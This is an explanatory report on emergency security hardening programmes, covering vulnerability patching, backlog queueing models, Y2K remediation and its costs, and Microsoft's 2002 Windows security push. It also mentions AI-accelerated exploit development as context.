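# What emergency security programmes achieve against a deadline, from Year 2000 repairs to AI-assisted attacks

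## What an emergency hardening programme is and how its success is measured

An emergency hardening programme is a short, intense effort to make computer systems safer before a known date, after a breach, or before attackers gain a new ability. For weeks or months, the organization moves staff and money from other work to fixing weak points that could cause its systems to fail or let an intruder in. Most of the staff then return to their usual jobs, whereas ordinary maintenance continues all year. The time limit makes the results hard to judge, because repairs can look impressive when the programme ends but have little effect a year later.

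Most of the weak points are vulnerabilities, or flaws, which are mistakes in software or its settings that let someone do what they should not be able to do. Some only let a user crash a program. Some of the worst allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own commands on someone else's computer over a network. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. A patch changes the software to remove the vulnerability. A mitigation makes the vulnerability harder to use without removing it, for example by blocking certain traffic or switching off the affected feature.

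### From discovery to installation

A flaw can sit in a program for years before anyone notices it. If the person who finds it means well, they report it privately to the vendor (the company or volunteer group that maintains the software). The vendor confirms the problem, then writes and tests a patch. The vendor also tells the public about the flaw, a step called disclosure, ideally on the day the patch comes out. Everyone who runs the software must then install the patch on their own machines.

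Coordinated disclosure depends on keeping vulnerabilities secret while they are being fixed. When the AI company Anthropic described its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched, so the company withheld the details.

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a patch exists. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, cite earlier work by Bilge and Dumitraş on 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. Those attacks lasted 312 days on average. The volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000 after disclosure, which alerts other attackers to a flaw as well as defenders.

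An attacker learns even more from the patch. By comparing the program before and after the change, they can work out what mistake the vendor corrected. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated this for five Microsoft programs, usually within a few minutes. They pointed out that anyone who received an update early could attack the machines still waiting for it. Their techniques did not work in all cases, and for most flaws the job remained slow and specialized. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. Their tests at Anthropic showed that AI models had cut the work of turning a patch into an attack from weeks to hours, although an attacker must still find targets and reach them undetected.

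The patch gap is the period when a patch is public but some machines lack it. A machine in the gap is usually in more danger than it was before the patch was announced. Vendors still publish patches because no other measure can fully replace them. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards institute NIST, notes that only a patch or an upgrade can remove a flaw completely and keep the software's functions.

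Patches are slow to install for some good reasons. Staff have to find out which machines run the affected software, check that the patch is genuine, test it, wait until the machines can be restarted, and confirm afterwards that the patch took effect. A mitigation can help protect the machines until the patch is installed, if someone has prepared one.

### Three kinds of deadline

The Year 2000 repairs had a fixed deadline. Many programs stored the year as two digits and would misread "00" on 1 January 2000. Managers knew the date years ahead and could plan backwards from it, and no adversary could bring it forward. The number of these errors was also finite, so the repairs could be finished.

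Other programmes begin when an attack is already under way, so the deadline has in effect passed. The standard example is Log4Shell, a flaw in software that developers had embedded in thousands of other packages. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) reports that someone disclosed the flaw before a fix was publicly available, which set off a race between defenders and attackers. In such programmes, mitigation tends to come before patching, and defenders must also look for intruders who are already inside, because patching the flaw does not remove them.

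AI has brought a more awkward kind of deadline, the capability deadline, which is when attackers are expected to gain an ability they now lack. Usually nobody knows this date except as a range. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, but it expected models with similar skills to be widely available soon, and The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* adds that some probably already were. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency that advises on cyber security, said researchers had shown that cheap models with freely downloadable weights could reproduce many of Mythos's discoveries. The assumption that hostile actors would trail the best models by many months was therefore "no longer safe", as quoted in iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*.

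A capability deadline has no announced date, and different attackers reach it at different times. An organization that plans for an early date may take staff off other work months too soon, while one that plans for a late date may still be patching when the attacks start. Attackers keep the new ability after the deadline, so a programme that stops then has prepared only for the earliest attacks.

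### Five measures of success

The most obvious measure is the share of systems fixed. To calculate it, an organization needs a list of all the systems that had the flaw, and the figure is only as accurate as that list. The percentage can also mislead because it doesn't show which systems are in the unpatched tail, meaning those still vulnerable after the first wave of fixing has ended. Souppaya and Scarfone consider an organization where 10% of machines remain unpatched. If those are the least important machines, staff have probably put their effort in the right place, but if they are the most important, the organization may have a major problem.

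Time to fix depends on when counting starts and ends. Counting from when the vendor is told of a flaw measures the vendor's speed, while counting from disclosure measures how long the public waited for a patch. An organization judging itself would count from the patch's release to its installation. The mean and median can also differ widely. In a study of 3,164 flaws with public exploit code, cited by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, the median time until someone published an exploit was 2 days and the mean was 91, because a minority of very late cases raised the mean.

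Public data on these intervals are poor. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy gathered records on 3,758 flaws with evidence of use in attacks. They found a disclosure date for 98% of the flaws and a patch date for 15.7%, but no dates for when vendors learned of the flaws. Many of the "exploitation dates" were the dates when a catalogue added the flaw. The best-known such catalogue, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue maintained by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), listed 287 flaws on its first day, 3 November 2021. Attacks on those flaws clearly did not all begin that day. Published averages of how fast attackers or vendors move are therefore somewhat suspect, and an organization's own installation records are a better guide to its performance.

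Breakage is the harm that fixes cause, such as outages, software that stops working with other software, and security settings that an update silently changes. Installing fixes faster gives attackers less time to exploit flaws, but it also gives testers less time to find breakage. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend that even in an emergency, an organization first install a patch on a few machines and watch for a few minutes to a few hours to see whether they fail.

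Displaced work is work that staff postponed or dropped because they had moved to the emergency. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours on Log4Shell, and the Cyber Safety Review Board found that this kind of effort delayed other critical work, including the response to other vulnerabilities. A count of installed patches does not measure that delay. A team that skipped routine patching during one emergency will also be slower in the next, because a new patch often requires earlier ones.

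The fifth measure is whether the gain lasts. A machine can lose a fix when someone uninstalls it, restores an old backup, or resets the machine to its factory settings. Across a whole organization, the more common threat is that new flaws keep appearing.

### The backlog model

A small piece of arithmetic shows how much that matters. Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026), in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, treat the unfixed flaws in an organization as a queue. In monthly steps their equation is:

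next month's backlog = this month's backlog + new flaws − flaws fixed

with the result never falling below zero. The number of flaws that an organization can fix in a given time is its remediation capacity.

In an invented example, an organization has 6,000 open flaws, finds 1,000 new ones a month and can fix 1,200 a month. The backlog shrinks by 200 a month, so clearing it takes 30 months. If management orders a three-month sprint and doubles capacity to 2,400, the backlog falls by 1,400 a month and stands at 1,800 when the sprint ends. If nothing else changed, the organization could then return to normal capacity and clear the rest in nine months.

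But suppose arrivals double to 2,000 a month just as the sprint team leaves. With capacity back at 1,200, the backlog grows by 800 a month and passes 6,000 again after five and a quarter months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations in May 2026 to prepare for a surge of urgent updates like this one, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

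| Time since the start | Backlog with the sprint | Backlog without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 3 months (sprint ends, arrivals double) | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| 6 months | 4,200 | 7,800 |
| 9 months | 6,600 | 10,200 |

The organization is now back where it began, but without the sprint it would have 3,600 more open flaws at every point after the third month. The sprint could not permanently stop the backlog from growing. To hold the backlog steady after the doubling, the organization would have to fix 2,000 flaws every month from then on, two thirds more than its normal capacity.

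Waits become a problem before arrivals exceed capacity. *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026), a study of repairs to the Linux kernel, applies a standard queueing result to a steady flow of work. The average wait grows with ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of capacity in use. If the invented organization has capacity for 1,200 arrivals, an increase from 1,000 to 1,100 raises this ratio from 5 to 11, so 10% more work more than doubles the average wait.

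The model is crude, mainly because it counts every flaw equally. A remote code execution flaw on a public web server and a minor fault on an isolated printer each add 1 to the backlog, so a team could halve its total by fixing the easiest flaws and leave the organization about as exposed as before. The usual severity score, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10 and helps distinguish such cases, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone will exploit the flaw.

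The size of the backlog also leaves out time. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, defines the dangerous period for a flaw as the time it takes to fix minus the time attackers need to build a reliable exploit. If a fix takes 30 days and an exploit takes 20 (again, invented numbers), the organization is exposed for 10 days. If AI makes the attackers ten times faster, the exploit takes 2 days and the exposure lasts 28, even though the backlog hasn't changed. Faghani's simulation also assumes that people sort flaws less well when too many arrive at once, so dangerous ones wait behind trivial ones. That seems plausible, but Faghani doesn't measure it.

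Managers also cannot freely move staff to wherever the need is greatest. Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, estimated what would happen if teams in five organizations lent each other staff for urgent fixes. The benefit ranged from none to very large, depending on whether anyone had both the right expertise and time to spare. In practice, flaws also arrive in bursts, and some fixes lead to further flaws that join the queue months or years later.

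Finally, some systems cannot be patched, because the vendor has stopped supporting the software or the machine has to run without interruption. If 600 of the 1,800 flaws left after the sprint were on such machines, extra repair capacity could not bring the backlog below 600. Defenders can instead isolate the machines, switch off functions that nobody needs, or retire them. Isolation also helps with machines that can be patched, because an intruder can often move from one machine to the next. Faghani argues that where a few hubs connect everything, dividing up a network can limit this spread better than faster fixing can. But in the paper's own table of results for such a network, doubling repair capacity left less risk (a score of 0.657) than division alone (0.828), and doing both left a score of 0.623.

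## Year 2000 repairs, 1996 to 2000

In the late 1990s, governments and companies around the world searched their software for a fault in how it handled dates and tried to remove it before 1 January 2000. Many organizations had incomplete lists of what they owned and too little time to repair all of it. Security teams faced both problems again in later emergencies.

### The fault and its repairs

Programmers had left out the first two digits of the year because computer storage was expensive. Suppose a pension office's program works out a person's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For someone born in 1935, the results are:

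- in 1999: 99 − 35 = 64
- in 2000: 00 − 35 = −35

A person born in 1935 would turn 65 in 2000 and should begin to receive a pension, but a program that stored only the last two digits of each year would calculate an age of −35 and probably reject the claim or stop with an error. A program that sorted records by date would put an invoice from 2000 (00) before one from 1999 (99), as though it were from 1900. Programs that handled future dates could go wrong years early, for example when someone in 1998 used a bank card that expired in 00. Some programs also failed to treat 2000 as a leap year. Years that end in 00 are usually not leap years, but 2000 was one because it is divisible by 400.

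The most thorough repair was to expand the year field to four digits, so that the calculation became 2000 − 1935 = 65. Programmers had to change every stored record and every program that read the records, and warn every outside organization that exchanged data with them.

Windowing was quicker because it left the records alone. The programmer picks a pivot year and adds a rule that guesses the century. With a pivot of 20, the rule is:

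- 00 to 19 mean 2000 to 2019
- 20 to 99 mean 1920 to 1999

The pension program now reads 00 as 2000 and 35 as 1935, and gets the right age. But the window covers only 100 years, so the program would read a birth year of 1915 as 2015. The repair also stops working in January 2020, when a program with this pivot reads the new year as 1920 and the original fault returns. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), from the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, warned that windowed software might run into trouble as its pivot year approached, and some of these repairs did fail in January 2020. A pivot of 20 relies on somebody replacing the software before 2020, which is much the same assumption that programmers had often made about 2000 when they first stored two digits.

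Windowing can also cause errors when two systems that each work correctly use different pivots. If a bank with a pivot of 50 sends a record of a loan that matures in "35", meaning 2035, a system with a pivot of 20 will read the year as 1935.

Some organizations set their computers' clocks back instead of making either repair. According to the Senate committee, most fixes outside the United States were temporary ones of this kind and would need replacing later.

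### Five phases of work

US federal agencies widely used a plan from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997) described the problem as technically simple but massive and divided the work into five phases.

1. **Awareness.** Senior managers learn what the fault could do to the agency, appoint a programme manager and give that person the authority to move staff and money.
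2. **Assessment.** Staff list every system, what work it supports and which other systems it exchanges data with. The list includes telephone switches and building controls, which computer departments often did not manage. Staff also look for programs that nobody can repair because the source code (the text that programmers edit) has gone missing.
3. **Renovation.** Programmers convert, replace or retire each system. Where one system has moved to four digits and its partner has not, they write a "bridge" that translates dates between the two.
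4. **Validation.** Testers check each program alone, then linked programs together, then the whole system, and finally the system with real data. They may need a separate set of computers on which they can simulate the year 2000 without corrupting live records.
5. **Implementation.** The agency puts the repaired systems back into service, sometimes running the old and new versions side by side.

GAO expected validation to take more than a year and to use over half of the budget. It estimated that formal testing still finds only 80 to 90% of software errors, and that the rest appear once people use the system. To leave time for testing and for correcting those later errors before the deadline, GAO wanted agencies to complete renovation by the middle of 1998 and the final tests by autumn 1999.

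Many agencies were already late. By the end of August 1997, only 12 of the 24 major departments and agencies had finished their assessments. The other 12 accounted for about 70% of the expected federal cost.

Since agencies might not have time to repair everything, GAO told them to sort their systems by the work each supported. It said they must convert or replace mission-critical systems, should convert those that supported other important functions, and could leave marginal ones until later. GAO also advised from the start that agencies might have to defer or cancel new systems to free up staff.

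This sorting was difficult for the Department of Defense, which began the repairs without knowing how many mission-critical systems it had. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) describes how the department eventually traced the path information took during each of its main missions, and then tested all the systems along that path together.

A National Academies study of the US Air Force found that it could be unclear where a system began and ended. Staff often could not tell where a system was, who used it or what they used it for. Many saw only their own small part of a system and assumed that dealing with the date fault was somebody else's job.

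In March 1999 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervised the agencies' work, shifted its focus from individual systems to 42 "high-impact" programmes, such as food stamps and the Medicare health insurance scheme. Many of these relied on state governments, banks and contractors. For each programme, OMB made one agency responsible for identifying all the partners, checking that they had adequate plans and making sure the whole service would work.

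### The count of repaired systems

From May 1997, agencies reported to OMB every quarter on how many mission-critical systems were compliant, meaning that they could correctly handle dates before and after the century change. The table draws on two statements to Congress by Joel Willemssen of GAO, *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1999) and *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). The December figure comes from Government Executive's *Agencies are 99.9 percent ready for year 2000* (1999).

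| Date | Share of federal mission-critical systems reported compliant |
|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% |
| August 1997 | 19% |
| November 1997 | 27% |
| February 1998 | 35% |
| May 1998 | 40% |
| August 1998 | 50% |
| November 1998 | 61% |
| February 1999 | 79% |
| March 1999 | 92% |
| October 1999 | 99% |
| December 1999 | 99.9% |

The official target was 100% readiness by March 1999. Eleven agencies missed it, and some of their unfinished systems processed Medicare claims. But the target fell nine months before the real deadline, so the late agencies had time to catch up. The early target also gave managers a reason to act in 1998, when 2000 still seemed far away.

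The share rose by 13 points in the single month before the target. Some of that rise presumably reflected work being completed, but agencies were reporting on themselves and had a strong incentive to call a system finished. The Department of Health and Human Services had reported that 54 systems run by outside contractors for Medicare were compliant. After an independent reviewer found serious problems, Willemssen told Congress that none of the 54 was ready. The Environmental Protection Agency counted 57 systems as compliant while reviewers were still checking them.

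The percentages also leave out systems that agencies had classed as less than mission-critical, so an agency could report 100% and still have a lot of faulty software.

### Plans for systems that would not be ready

In November 1999 John Koskinen, who led the president's Year 2000 council, told Congress that the country's basic infrastructure was ready but that "not every system will be fixed", according to International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999). Agencies therefore needed contingency plans for how staff would keep services going if computers failed. These plans also had to cover failures elsewhere, because an agency that had repaired all its own systems could still lose electricity or telephone service.

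By February 1999 the major departments had listed more than 400 core functions for such plans to cover. Willemssen had urged OMB to set dates for testing the plans as well as writing them, because staff might otherwise discover during a failure that a plan did not work.

Guam's replacement systems for food stamps, Medicaid and several other benefits were not ready in time, so staff followed its contingency plans and processed the cases by hand.

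A "day one" plan covered the hours around midnight and the days that followed. Staff opened command centres, inspected buildings and tested important systems before the public needed them. The date helped because 1 January 2000 was a Saturday and many offices were closed until Monday. At the Oak Ridge nuclear site, a weekend test of the system that tracks nuclear material showed that one part of the software had begun labelling files with four-digit years while another still expected two digits. Staff moved the data on magnetic tape until programmers corrected the fault.

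A national information centre collected reports from agencies, states and industries at least twice a day from 28 December to 7 January. The reporting bodies marked each service green, yellow or red, depending on how far its capacity had fallen. Willemssen found that the system worked well for spotting serious disruption, though it was never meant to record every small error.

### What the repairs cost

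The federal government spent about $8.4 billion between 1996 and 2000. The Commerce Department estimated that US government and business together spent about $100 billion, while the research firm Gartner estimated $150 to $225 billion. The Senate committee cites two worldwide estimates, $320 billion from the research firm International Data Corporation and $500 billion from a *Newsweek* journalist. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations and the World Bank set up to help countries share information, estimated that private organizations alone had spent $200 billion.

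These figures are rough, partly because nobody agreed on what to count. Many companies replaced old computers instead of repairing them, and would have bought new ones within a few years anyway. The Commerce Department pointed out that some of this spending was for purchases made early. But the totals probably leave out much of the cost of putting off other projects.

### What failed at the rollover

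Several important systems failed. A Defense Department ground station could not process data from intelligence satellites and did not return to full operation until 3 January. A system that warns aircraft of sudden changes in wind near the ground stopped working at eight sites, in one case for more than two hours. It had no backup, so Willemssen judged that the failure could have affected flights in severe weather. A fault at a bank delayed at least $50 million in Medicare payments by one day.

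Perhaps the most widespread failure came from an upgrade that merchants had not installed. The vendor of a card payment program had told its users in February 1999 that they would need the upgrade, but more than 7,000 small merchants still lacked it in January 2000. Their systems charged customers more than once, producing over 470,000 duplicate transactions. The card companies refused to settle payments for these merchants until they upgraded, and more than 5,800 had done so by 19 January.

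Other failures came from the repairs themselves. In Manatee County, Florida, changes meant to fix the date problem produced water bills with the wrong data, and 20,000 customers got their corrected bills a month late. In Milwaukee, a telephone company's software update for 2000 introduced so many errors into the government listings of its directory that the company had to reprint those listings. The Senate committee collected these cases from news services and other sources, and could not confirm each one.

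The true number of failures was certainly higher than the official count. Companies had no reason to announce faults they had already corrected, and 32 countries reported no incidents to the international centre, although reliable news services had reported some there. No large or lasting failure of electricity, telephones or banking occurred, and such a failure would have been much harder to hide.

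### What organizations postponed and what they kept

Once the date had passed, agencies had to return to the less important systems they had skipped and replace their temporary fixes with permanent ones. In September 2000, GAO reported that agencies were only then turning to investments they had deferred for the repairs, and it expected them to start several large projects very soon.

The rush also created security risks. To meet the deadline, organizations gave outside contractors access to systems that only trusted staff had used before. GAO criticized the Federal Aviation Administration for letting foreign nationals work on sensitive air traffic software. The Senate committee did not know what harm, if any, had followed.

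The clearest lasting gain was a complete inventory of computer systems, which no federal agency had before the repairs, according to Koskinen. Agencies that now had one could see which systems depended on each other, and the housing department soon used its inventory for other projects. Some departments also kept their test plans and the tools they used to check code. Several reported better configuration management, the practice of recording and approving every change to a system so that staff know exactly what is running.

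The evidence for these gains is weaker than it looks, because GAO relied on agencies' own accounts without checking them and wrote only nine months after the rollover. In the same month, GAO summarized audits that had found significant security weaknesses at 24 of the largest agencies, including poor control over software changes. Better configuration management should have prevented that poor control, so the improvement cannot have spread very far.

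In research published in 2006 and cited in the National Academies study, Anderson and others found that companies that had invested heavily in computing before 2000 were better placed to do business online afterwards. That may partly reflect the kind of company that invests heavily in computers, but it suggests that some of the spending had benefits beyond repairing dates.

### Did the repairs avert a disaster?

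The quiet rollover could mean either that the repairs worked or that there had never been much to repair. The Senate committee concluded that the spending had been necessary, because testimony and research in 1998 and early 1999 had shown that the threat was real and that doing less would have been too risky. The international centre also held that the date fault would have seriously disrupted financial, health and government services if nobody had acted.

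John Quiggin, an Australian economist, argued in 1999 that the Year 2000 fault would do little harm. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) accepted that the repairs had prevented some minor problems but argued that most of the money had been wasted. He thought organizations should have chosen "fix on failure", repairing a program only if something went wrong, for all but a few critical systems that had to run without interruption.

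His main evidence came from places that had done little to prepare. Italy's official Year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and the country worked only on critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Yet Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did many small firms and schools that had made no repairs.

Quiggin also pointed out that many organizations had begun their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting programs were already handling the new dates. Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported a critical system failure in 1999, so Quiggin reasoned that the best forecast for 2000 was also zero critical failures, even without further repairs.

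Defenders of the spending had several replies to the comparison between countries, including that countries such as Italy depended less on computers. Quiggin called this absurd for a rich country where computers were everywhere. He added that countries with older computers should have suffered more if the official account were right, because old mainframe programs were the most likely to contain the fault.

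The international centre tried to show that countries had spent roughly in proportion to their dependence on computers. But its index of spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. A 159-fold difference after this adjustment is hard to reconcile with the centre's claim.

A better reply is that late starters paid less for the same work. In 1996 repairs were estimated to cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected the cost to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reports that automated tools instead cut the cost to a few pennies per line. Late starters could also look up which kinds of equipment others had already tested and found harmless. The Senate committee added that many countries had repaired more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders noticed, and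 that some had extra staff ready to run services by hand.

Quiggin also answered this, arguing that if borrowing other people's fixes worked so well, Australia should have done it too. That is a fair point for a single country, at least in hindsight, but it does not work for the whole world, because the early starters had to pay for the tools and tests before anyone could borrow them. A manager in 1996 also could not have known that the price would fall, when the experts expected it to rise.

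Italy did repair critical systems, so its experience is evidence that a narrow programme could be enough, which is roughly what Quiggin recommended. It provides little evidence of what would have happened with no repairs.

Fix on failure seems to have worked for small firms. Surveys before the rollover found that more than 70% of companies had already experienced date faults. The companies corrected them, and the public noticed almost none. But the duplicate card charges show that customers can bear some of the cost when a small firm waits for a failure.

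The strategy is much riskier for a large organization with many connected systems. If dozens fail in the same week, the repair staff cannot work on them all at once, and finding a single fault can take weeks. Quiggin returned to the subject 25 years later in *Y2K*, and a software engineer replied that their team had found faults that would have affected a laboratory company serving millions of patients in Queensland. Medical samples spoil, so even a short failure would have meant lost tests and an urgent backlog.

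Quiggin agreed that the repairs had succeeded in organizations of that kind, but he objected to the rest of the work. He had sat on the board of a government body that mostly produced reports, and its instructions even included checking whether the microwave ovens were compliant.

The evidence on devices like these firmly supports him. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3% of embedded chips (the small computers inside other equipment) to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The international centre acknowledged that when such equipment did fail, it often only gave operators incorrect information and kept running. The prediction that power grids and telephone networks would collapse therefore had little basis.

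However, timing weakens Quiggin's argument from 1999. By February of that year, federal agencies had already reported that 79% of their critical systems were compliant. The lack of failures in 1999 could have justified cancelling later work, such as the campaigns aimed at small businesses, but it came too late to prevent most of the spending on large systems.

The most direct evidence of what would have happened without repairs comes from the systems that nobody repaired in time. A power station in Kazakhstan had no money to replace its faulty systems, so its staff controlled the process by hand, watching 250 devices on each power unit. Medicare contractors received more than 50,000 claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly from clinics and other providers that had not upgraded. Staff could cope with such problems one at a time. If the payment systems of Medicare, the tax authority and the large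 banks had all failed in the same week, people would probably have faced long delays and a great deal of hardship. The repairs to critical systems were therefore very likely worth making, but much of the checking of devices and minor software was not.

Nobody can say how much of the money falls on each side of that line. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its government published a 17-page report that did not compare costs and benefits. The National Academies study suggests that people lost interest because they took the lack of catastrophe to mean that nothing had been at stake. Quiggin's explanation is that a manager who argued for fewer repairs would have gained little by being right and could have been sued after a failure, whereas a manager who overspent could always say that the repairs had worked. Both sides also had reputations to defend, since the official reports came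 largely from bodies that had run or overseen the work, and Quiggin had made his prediction in public.

### Why the task was manageable

GAO suggested that the government could use the same approach for other computing problems. OMB replied that the Year 2000 problem had been much simpler than security because it was finite and had a fixed deadline, whereas security involved a rapidly changing threat.

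The fixed date helped even those who could not repair their systems in time. The Australian Treasury thought most firms would cope because they had time "to plan alternative arrangements" for use until they had fixed the problem, according to its advice quoted in The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

Programmers also knew what kind of mistake to look for. It appeared in millions of places, so one tool could search many programs for it, and a tester could check a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. This is largely why the price per line fell so far.

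Nobody was trying to exploit the Year 2000 fault, so organizations could discuss it openly. In October 1998, Congress passed a law limiting the legal risk for companies that shared what they knew. The Food and Drug Administration ran a public website listing which medical devices had the problem, and received about 317,000 inquiries in a year and a half. A similar public list of devices with unpatched security flaws would help attackers choose their targets.

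The lack of an adversary also made it safer to leave minor systems until last. A faulty date in a minor program usually harmed only its users, who would soon notice it, whereas an intruder can use a minor system to reach an important one and will try to avoid detection.

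## Security sprints after attacks: Microsoft in 2002 and 2023, the US government in 2015

In early 2002 Microsoft stopped work on new Windows features for about two months so its engineers could look for security flaws. In 2015 the US government gave its agencies 30 days to strengthen their defences, and in 2023 Microsoft began a second programme that was still running in 2026. All three followed successful attacks. Unlike the Year 2000 teams, these teams faced an unknown number of different flaws and attackers who were already looking for them.

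### Why Microsoft stopped work on Windows

Two worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to another), Code Red and Nimda, spread through machines running Microsoft software in the summer and autumn of 2001. Microsoft first gave customers tools to secure and update their existing machines. In *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, Lipner, then the company's director of security assurance, described this to Stevenson as a short-term response. Customers would keep needing patches as long as Microsoft shipped software with the same kinds of mistakes.

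The developers of the Common Language Runtime, a component that runs other programs, had already taken a more drastic approach in November and December 2001. Just before its release, they stopped other work and dealt only with security until they thought the component was safe enough. Lipner's group adapted their plan for Windows, which had close to 9,000 contributors and much more old code. In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent all staff a memo that put security ahead of new features. Lipner said the work would not have reached every development group without this backing.

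The halt came late in the development of what became Windows Server 2003, when some customers were already running a trial version. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, call this timing a historical accident, but they came to see an advantage in it. Reviewers saw nearly finished software, including old code that was unchanged in the new version and that nobody would otherwise have had much reason to read.

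### What the engineers did

In the last week of January 2002, about four people trained 8,500 others to write secure code, with separate courses for developers, testers and program managers. From 1 February, everyone who worked on Windows dealt only with security. *Inside the Windows security push* (Howard and Lipner, 2003) describes two months of work on the product's design, code and documentation.

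The teams began with threat modelling. For each part of Windows, engineers listed what an attacker might want and the routes an outsider could take to reach it, then checked whether anything blocked each route. Microsoft (2003) reported that this analysis uncovered half of the bugs engineers found during the push. It also helped them choose which code to read first by comparing how exposed each part was and how much harm a mistake there could do. Lipner's group gave top priority to the sample code that came with Windows. Windows never ran these samples, but outside programmers copied them, along with any flaws, into their own products.

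Developers then reviewed the code, and every file in Windows needed a developer's sign-off. Microsoft kept the signatures in a database. If someone later reported a flaw, managers could ask how it had been missed, as Lipner explained at a conference covered by MCPmag's *Microsoft Exec* (2002).

Scanning tools helped with some common mistakes, especially buffer overruns, in which a program writes more data into a fixed-size area of memory than it can hold. The excess can spill into neighbouring memory, and an attacker may be able to make the computer run it as instructions. Microsoft also built Windows Server 2003 with a compiler option that stops a program with an error in many such cases. The mistake is still there, but an attacker is more likely to crash the program than to take it over.

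Engineers could not find every flaw, so they also reduced the number of features an outsider could reach. Microsoft had previously switched on almost any feature a customer might want. In Windows Server 2003, it switched off more than 20 services by default or gave them less power over the rest of the machine. One was the web server, Internet Information Services, which Code Red had attacked. Many customers might not have known they were running it. A flaw in a service that is off by default still needs a patch, but attackers cannot use it against most machines.

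Some old features were too widely used to remove, so Microsoft switched them off and warned customers that later versions would not have them. The safer settings could also be a nuisance. Lipner tried to move his data through a shared folder on a test version of Windows and got an "Access Denied" message, because new shared folders were now read-only by default.

The teams spent the two-month push mainly looking for flaws, and the repairs took much longer. By the end of March, they had made some design changes and started to fix the flaws they had found. They did much of the remaining repair and testing on the normal development schedule. In September Lipner still expected the server version to come out by the end of 2002, but Microsoft released it on 24 April 2003.

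### What the push cost

Lipner put the effort at 1,400 to 1,500 work years in two months. That agrees with 8,500 people working full time for a sixth of a year, or about 1,417 work years. A financial vice-president estimated the cost at $100 million, which Lipner thought was "probably on the low end". He was very likely right, since $100 million over 1,450 work years is only about $69,000 per work year to cover salary, benefits and office space.

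Later accounts give larger numbers. Microsoft wrote in 2003 that the security push involved more than 11,000 engineers and lasted ten weeks. Microsoft's *When It Comes to Protection from Vulnerabilities, Process Trumps "Many Eyes"* reports more than 13,000 employees and a cost of over $200 million. That cost may cover more than the push. According to MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003), chief executive Steve Ballmer used the $200 million figure at the launch of Windows Server 2003 for Trustworthy Computing, the wider campaign that began with Gates's memo.

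None of these figures accounts for delayed releases. Thurrott (2002), in *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*, reported that Microsoft had halted three Windows releases for 10 to 12 weeks. Two were service packs, which bundle earlier fixes for existing users. Those users had to wait for the packs, although Microsoft kept issuing individual security patches, and the Windows XP pack included many improvements from the security push.

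The teams behind Office, the database program SQL Server, the email program Exchange and several other products ran their own security pushes between March and July, each lasting one to two months. Because the teams took turns, Microsoft never had to stop all its development at once.

### Flaw counts before and after

Microsoft issues a security bulletin when it patches a flaw or a group of related flaws. Microsoft compared the number of bulletins before and after the pushes for three products:

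| Product and period | Without the push | After the push |
|---|---|---|
| Windows server, first 320 days on sale (critical or important bulletins only) | 40 (Windows 2000) | 9 (Windows Server 2003) |
| SQL Server 2000, 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000, 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |

For Windows servers, this is a reduction of 78%, but other counts show a smaller one. Microsoft later said that Windows Server 2003 had 63% fewer critical or important flaws than Windows 2000 in its first year. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gave totals of 62 and 24 bulletins, a fall of 61%.

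Critics objected that when Windows 2000 came out, Microsoft rated bulletins on a different scale, which had no "important" level between critical and moderate. Microsoft replied in *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that it had re-rated the old bulletins by the new rules. That made the comparison fairer, but the raters worked for Microsoft and knew which product each bulletin concerned.

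A lower rating can also mean that a flaw is harder to reach, even if programmers made as many mistakes. In the two years after Windows Server 2003 came out, Microsoft issued one bulletin for its web server, and the flaw was in a component that customers had to install separately. If every machine had included that component, the same mistake would have exposed many more customers. Customers were safer, but some of that improvement came from the default settings rather than the code review.

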